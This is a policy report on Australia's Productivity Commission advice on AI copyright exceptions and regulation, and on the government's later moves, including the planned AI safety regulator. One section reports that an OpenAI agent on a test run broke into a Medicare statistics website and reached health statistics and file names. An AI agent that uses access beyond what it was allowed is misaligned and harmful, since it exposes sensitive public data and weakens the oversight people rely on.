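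Musicians also gave evidence. Holly Rankin, who performs as Jack River, said an exception would legalise "the theft of Australian culture at scale". She also opposed opt-out schemes because they set individual artists against billion-dollar companies. Adam Briggs, a Yorta Yorta rapper, worried that ordinary copyright licences might not respect cultural protocols on who may tell a story and when. Dean Ormston, the head of APRA AMCOS, told the committee that "a phone call" from technology companies was missing. OpenAI did not respond to an invitation to appear, and the Tech Council reportedly had nobody available.

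Startup Daily quoted King as saying that the Commission had received "over 400 submissions in relation to copyright" since August, but the Guardian and Brennan attributed the 400 figure to Abramson and did not limit it to copyright. The Commission later wrote of "hundreds" of submissions on the exception.

King told the committee that the exception was "an option rather than recommendations". He was right about its formal status, and The Guardian was wrong to call it a "key recommendation".

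But the Commission had not treated its options equally. It gave licensing a few paragraphs, while it discussed the exception at length, surveyed similar laws abroad and defended the idea against the "blank cheque" objection before anyone had responded. Startup Daily also reported that the Commission's chair, Danielle Wood, had publicly suggested that copyright changes could help local AI companies compete. APRA AMCOS still overstated its case when it said the Commission had a "clear preference" for weaker copyright. The Commission most wanted to test the exception, but it had not committed to one and had listed several reasons to doubt that it would achieve much.

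### Final recommendation 2.1

The government ruled out an exception in October 2025, two months before the Commission released its final report. The Commission noted the decision but gave its own reasons for waiting.

It began by sorting training material by how hard it is to license. Developers can freely use some material, such as works whose copyright has expired. They need licences for books, music, films and journal articles, but can easily find the owners, who often already sell rights. The open web is much harder to license because it includes small websites and posts on large platforms that do not license their users' content.

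This helps explain why creators and developers disagreed so sharply about licensing. A developer might license a large music catalogue with one phone call, but could not do the same for more than 200 million active websites, many of which have owners nobody can identify. Each site is also worth so little to a developer that negotiating could cost more than the licence. Yet Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, supplies an estimated 70–90% of the training data for many language models. The Commission therefore agreed with creators about licensing books and music, and with Weatherall about licensing much of the other material.

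It thought the government should leave the developing licensing markets alone and did not yet know enough to act on the open web. Three matters were uncertain:

- **Overseas law.** By May 2025 AI developers faced more than 40 cases in the United States, few of which had reached an appeal court. If American courts required licences for most training, Australia would become relatively more attractive.
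- **Creators' incomes.** AI could help creators work faster and raise demand for their work, or it could compete with them. If it reduced the supply of new human work, AI models would also have less to learn from.
- **Licensing of the open web.** Companies such as Cloudflare were developing tools that let a website block AI crawlers or charge them for each visit, but it was unclear how well these would work.

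An exception introduced too early could stop licensing markets from developing. Repealing it later might not undo the harm, because models trained in the meantime would retain what they had learned. The Commission also doubted that an exception could be limited to the open web, since owners publish many works both online and in print. The European Union's opt-out system offered little guidance, because owners were unsure how to opt out and developers could not tell which owners had done so.

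The Commission also considered extended collective licensing, under which a collecting society licenses the works of non-members too, unless those non-members opt out. It expected this to be difficult to run, because the society might need records for hundreds of millions of websites. Developers could also avoid the fees by training their models in countries where copying was free.

CSIRO and a group representing schools wanted a narrower exception for non-commercial use, which was closer to King's argument about research. The Commission said that research can lead to commercial products, and that clarifying the existing research exception might be enough. It did not explain separately why uncertainty about commercial licensing markets should delay a change limited to research.

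Under recommendation 2.1, the government would spend three years monitoring licensing markets for open web material, AI's effect on creators' royalties, and the limits overseas courts set on copyright exceptions. If the issues remain unresolved, the government "could" set up an independent review. The review might consider whether copyright still hinders AI training on open web material, and whether copyright is still the right way to encourage new work.

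The Commission called waiting "the productivity maximising option", although it had no modelling to compare the options. The recommendation does not define what would count as resolved or name an agency to do the monitoring. Tracking royalties would also miss some losses, such as those of an illustrator who gets less work because clients use AI.

In August, King and Abramson had written that the status quo did not seem to be working for creators or for people investing in AI. In December they recommended keeping it for at least three years. The Commission still believed that copyright made Australia less attractive for training AI, but it now gave more weight to the licensing deals that creators had pointed to and to the risk of disrupting them. ARIA welcomed the Commission's recognition that licensing markets were developing. Several creators had also asked for developers to be required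 to disclose their training material, but the Commission set out arguments on both sides and did not recommend this. It also left open the possibility of a later exception if American courts interpreted fair use broadly, open web licensing failed to develop and AI did little damage to creative incentives.

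## What did the government do next?

The government left the mandatory guardrails out of its National AI Plan and ruled out a text and data mining (TDM) exception, both before the Commission released its final report. The government returned to both subjects in 2026, and by December it was planning an AI safety regulator and consulting on new ways for developers to train AI on Australian work, but neither proposal had become law.

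### From an AI act to existing law

When the interim report came out, ministers had not agreed on whether Australia needed an AI law. The Guardian's *Labor under pressure on plans to regulate AI* (2025) described their positions. Ed Husic, the former industry minister, had planned a standalone AI act. His successor, Tim Ayres, treated legislation as one of several undecided matters and wanted unions to have more say. Andrew Leigh, the productivity minister, favoured little intervention, and Jim Chalmers, the Treasurer, wanted a "sensible middle path". Andrew Bragg, the opposition's productivity spokesman, mocked the number of positions. His own position was close to King's. He wanted the government to ask regulators how well they were enforcing existing laws before it added more.

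The government also had contrary advice from a Senate committee on AI adoption. The committee's *Final report* (Parliament of Australia, 2024) had recommended dedicated legislation for the whole economy, the third of the industry department's three options, and that the law explicitly list general-purpose models as high-risk.

The *National AI Plan* (2025), published by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, settled the question of mandatory guardrails for now. Its safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, does not mention them. The chapter makes existing law "the foundation" for dealing with AI's risks and leaves each regulator responsible for harms in its own field. It also relies on voluntary guidance for businesses, including six recommended practices, and on explaining how current laws apply to AI.

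The chapter also covers some of the reviews the Commission had wanted the government to finish. Treasury had found that consumers had the same protections for AI products as for any others, and identified only minor points to clarify. The copyright review was still under way.

The main new body was the AI Safety Institute, which Ayres had announced shortly before the plan. It would test and monitor AI systems for dangerous capabilities and for harm to people affected by their use. It would also advise regulators, who would report gaps in the law to it and remain responsible for enforcement.

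The plan's method is close to what the Commission advised, but its commitments are looser. It does not require AI-specific law to be a last resort, and it sets no timetable for completing the reviews. The government said it "will not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proves necessary.

Nothing on the public record shows that the Commission's advice caused the change. The safety chapter does not mention the Commission, and the plan came out before the final report, so the interim report was the only published advice from the Commission that could have influenced it. The interim report may well have helped ministers who already disliked the idea of an AI act. But the act's main advocate had lost the industry portfolio before the Commission published anything, and business groups were also asking for delay.

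The government did not respond to the Senate committee until 1 April 2026. The Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) repeats the plan's position that established laws remain the foundation.

### The Office of AI and King's reply

By July 2026 the AI Safety Institute was fully operational. *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), a page on independent MP Kate Chaney's website, quotes Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, as saying that the government would pursue AI safety "through every relevant agency and regulator". He did not want to make a single agency responsible for it.

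The governing Labor Party was still divided. According to Inside Story, some in the party wanted minimal regulation and legal exemptions to attract leading AI companies, while others wanted much tighter control. On 15 July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tried to take charge of the debate in a speech at the University of Sydney.

In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese (2026) announced an Office of AI in his own department and mandatory Australian Standards for AI, with legislation to reach Parliament early in 2027. Most of the detail concerned large data centres, whose operators would have to underwrite new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid and minimise water use. Albanese, Ayres and Charlton wrote in a media release of the same title that the standards would also cover AI training.

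The July standards therefore differed in scope from the guardrails. They dealt with building data centres and training models, whereas the guardrails would have applied to an employer that used AI to screen CVs. Albanese said he did not aim to "legislate for every possible eventuality or risk". He also said Australia would be the first country to bring these issues into one national framework. The ADM+S Centre called this claim overstated because the European Union had adopted its AI Act in 2024.

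King replied on 27 July in *On AI, Australia is finally asking the right questions* (King, 2026). He called the speech "a landmark" and said the Commission strongly supported the government's policy of "review and adapt", which was in effect the gap analyses the Commission had proposed. He did not say that the government had taken the policy from the Commission. He thought it "naïve" to try to cover all of AI's harms and benefits in a single set of laws.

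King was describing the National AI Plan more than Albanese's speech. Albanese had said little about reviewing existing law, and had presented the "issue-by-issue, sector by sector" approach as now needing central coordination. King also welcomed that coordination, calling the Office of AI "common sense". He supported national rules for data centres if they were "targeted and proportionate", since rules meant to solve every problem might deter investment. He saw no need for Australia to build its own expensive AI model, and preferred to secure access to foreign models through agreements with allied countries. He ended by warning against "knee-jerk regulation".

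The government was meanwhile adapting some existing laws. The Attorney-General's Department said the government's AI safety priorities included further privacy reform and a digital duty of care that would make AI companies build in safety from the start. The duty of care was already before Parliament as an amendment to online safety law. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's November report on the bill, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), lists risk assessments and complaint processes among the bill's main provisions. Two of the ten guardrails had included similar duties, but the bill places them within an existing law, much as the Commission had recommended.

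In September the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet opened consultation on the standards. Its paper *Getting it right* (2026) proposes requirements for large data centres and separate conditions for AI training, which cover security and safety, investment in local skills and research, and support for creative and media workers.

### The Medicare breach and the planned regulator

The same month, the government learned that an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, had broken into a government website in June. Mitchell's *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the agent was on a test run about public spending on medicines when it entered a statistics service for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It reached aggregate health statistics and file names, but OpenAI said it had no indication that the agent had reached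 patients' personal details. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reported that new laws from 2027 might require companies to report such breaches.

*From patchwork to playbook*, by Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) for the law firm Clayton Utz, explained that both Houses had already set up the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August. Its wide remit included whether existing law was adequate. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported that the committee sent Albanese early advice in October. The committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety, and letting companies train new models in Australia only if security agencies got early access to those models. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the committee that the company would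 support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

On 10 November the government said it would create a dedicated AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could impose "significant penalties" on AI companies that breached mandatory safety and security duties, refused independent checks of their models or failed to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. The safety and security duties would form part of the Australian standards, which in July had mostly covered energy, water and the terms of investment.

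The announcement reversed Charlton's position of four months earlier that no single agency should be in charge. It also revived part of the guardrails plan, since independent checks would serve some of the same purposes as the testing and certification duties proposed in 2024. But the new duties were for AI companies, and the government did not propose to extend them to every business that uses AI for a high-risk purpose. The duty to notify the government of incidents was not part of any of the ten guardrails.

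The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach, but several of these committed it only to considering changes. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one recommendation, to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Another is to consider criminal law reforms, possibly including an offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to stop its model from causing harm.

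The government announced the new rules but did not publish the full review, apparently for national security reasons. The Commission had wanted the government to publish its gap analyses. Without the full review, it is hard to judge whether existing law had failed. When asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly.

The joint committee tabled its final report on 24 November. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reported more than 40 recommendations, including a safety regulator and a permanent parliamentary committee on AI. The committee acknowledged that Albanese had already announced plans for mandatory protections. At the start of December, the government's planned regulator still needed legislation.

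### Copyright: an exception ruled out

In August 2025, ministers were more united on copyright than on an AI act. The Guardian reported that Chalmers and other ministers had no plans to change copyright law. Albanese said "copyright and intellectual property is important", though he also wanted the productivity gains from AI. Tony Sheldon, a Labor senator who had chaired the earlier Senate inquiry, went further and wrote that the government "will not compromise our copyright laws".

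In October the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, ruled out a text and data mining exception. According to the National AI Plan, this decision gave "certainty" to creators and media workers. The Attorney-General's Department would instead consult its Copyright and AI Reference Group, a forum for interested organisations, on "possible updates" to the law.

The decision did not change the law, because Australia had no such exception to repeal. But it was firmer than the Commission's final advice, which left open the possibility of adding one later.

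Albanese made a stronger promise in his July 2026 speech. He said no company should use Australian books, music, art or news to train AI "without the artist's control", including control over the price, and called anything less "theft". He said the law would spell this out, but the ADM+S Centre observed that he did not clearly explain what such a law might look like.

In his reply, King repeated the Commission's advice not to rush. He said AI-related exceptions faced many legal challenges in the countries that had them, and were unlikely to give technology companies the clarity they wanted. He also wrote that Australia's current laws underpinned licensing agreements that "properly reward Australian creators". This was a marked change from September 2025, when he told senators that copyright law was not fit for purpose. His advice to wait also applied to new protections for artists, although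 his examples were all about exceptions.

### The leaked options

On 15 September 2026 the independent senator David Pocock tabled confidential consultation documents titled "AI on Australian Terms". Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) described two options:

- a developer that had made financial deals with enough rights companies could train on any unprotected Australian material;
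- a developer would make deals with rights holders' organisations and collecting societies, which could also license the work of non-members in the same industry.

Under either option, creators who wanted to keep their work out of AI training would have to "digitally protect" it.

The first option resembled a statutory licence, because the law, rather than the copyright owner, would grant permission. The second was a form of extended collective licensing, which the Commission had expected to be difficult to run. Both relied on an opt-out, and the Commission had already noted the confusion over the European Union's opt-out.

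Pocock accused the government of saying one thing in public and another in consultation. Michaelia Cash, the shadow attorney-general, called the proposal "a text and data mining exception with an opt-out bolted on". Her description fits the first option better than the second. A photographer who had no deal and had not protected her pictures might receive nothing under the first option, as under an exception, while a collecting society would at least negotiate for her under the second. Both options are hard to reconcile with Albanese's promise that artists would control the price of their work, because artists who did nothing would lose the right to refuse. The government replied that it was still consulting and wanted creators to have both control and compensation.

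AI companies were pressing for change. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, reportedly said the company "isn't ready" to discuss training models in Australia while copyright stood in the way. Dean Ormston of APRA AMCOS accused the companies of using their size to pressure governments into removing an obligation to pay. He said his organisation wanted AI training in Australia if developers paid for licences: "Tell us what you need and we'll negotiate a price." APRA AMCOS told the joint committee in its submission that no major AI platform had asked to license Australian copyright material in four years, which, if true, means the companies asked for a way around licensing before testing whether it would work.

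Another deal that month suggested copyright affects investment in training more than other AI investment. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to lease part of a proposed $32 billion data centre hub in Queensland, which still needed council approval. Information Age reported that Anthropic was expected to use it to run its models, not train them, unless the law changed.

### Payment or permission

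In its October letter, the joint committee asked the government to review copyright settings because overseas developers were training on Australian work without paying for it. Jonno Duniam, the Liberal senator who co-chaired the committee, said owners needed control over their material and compensation for its use.

In recommendation 31 of its final report, the committee asks the government to make it "easier and fairer" for creators to get paid by companies that train large language models in Australia, with strong penalties for companies that do not comply. As worded, the recommendation applies only to training in Australia, so it would bring creators no money from the overseas training that the committee had complained about in October. Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators’ work*, an opinion piece for Lawyers Weekly, noted that the committee had not explained how payment would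 work. In related recommendations, the committee calls for developers to disclose their training data, which the Commission had declined to recommend a year earlier.

Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026) presented the report as a win for the government because opposition members had backed it. But they had agreed to the principle of payment, not to either of the leaked options. The music industry still opposed changing the law. In *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence*, APRA AMCOS welcomed the committee's finding that creators must keep control of their work.

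Shine Lawyers had opened an investigation on 20 November into a possible class action against OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Anthropic, reportedly the first of its kind in Australia. Bansal saw a conflict between this and a payment scheme, because the scheme would let developers train their models if they paid, while the plaintiffs would argue that developers needed consent first. In early December the government was still consulting, with draft copyright legislation expected in early 2027.
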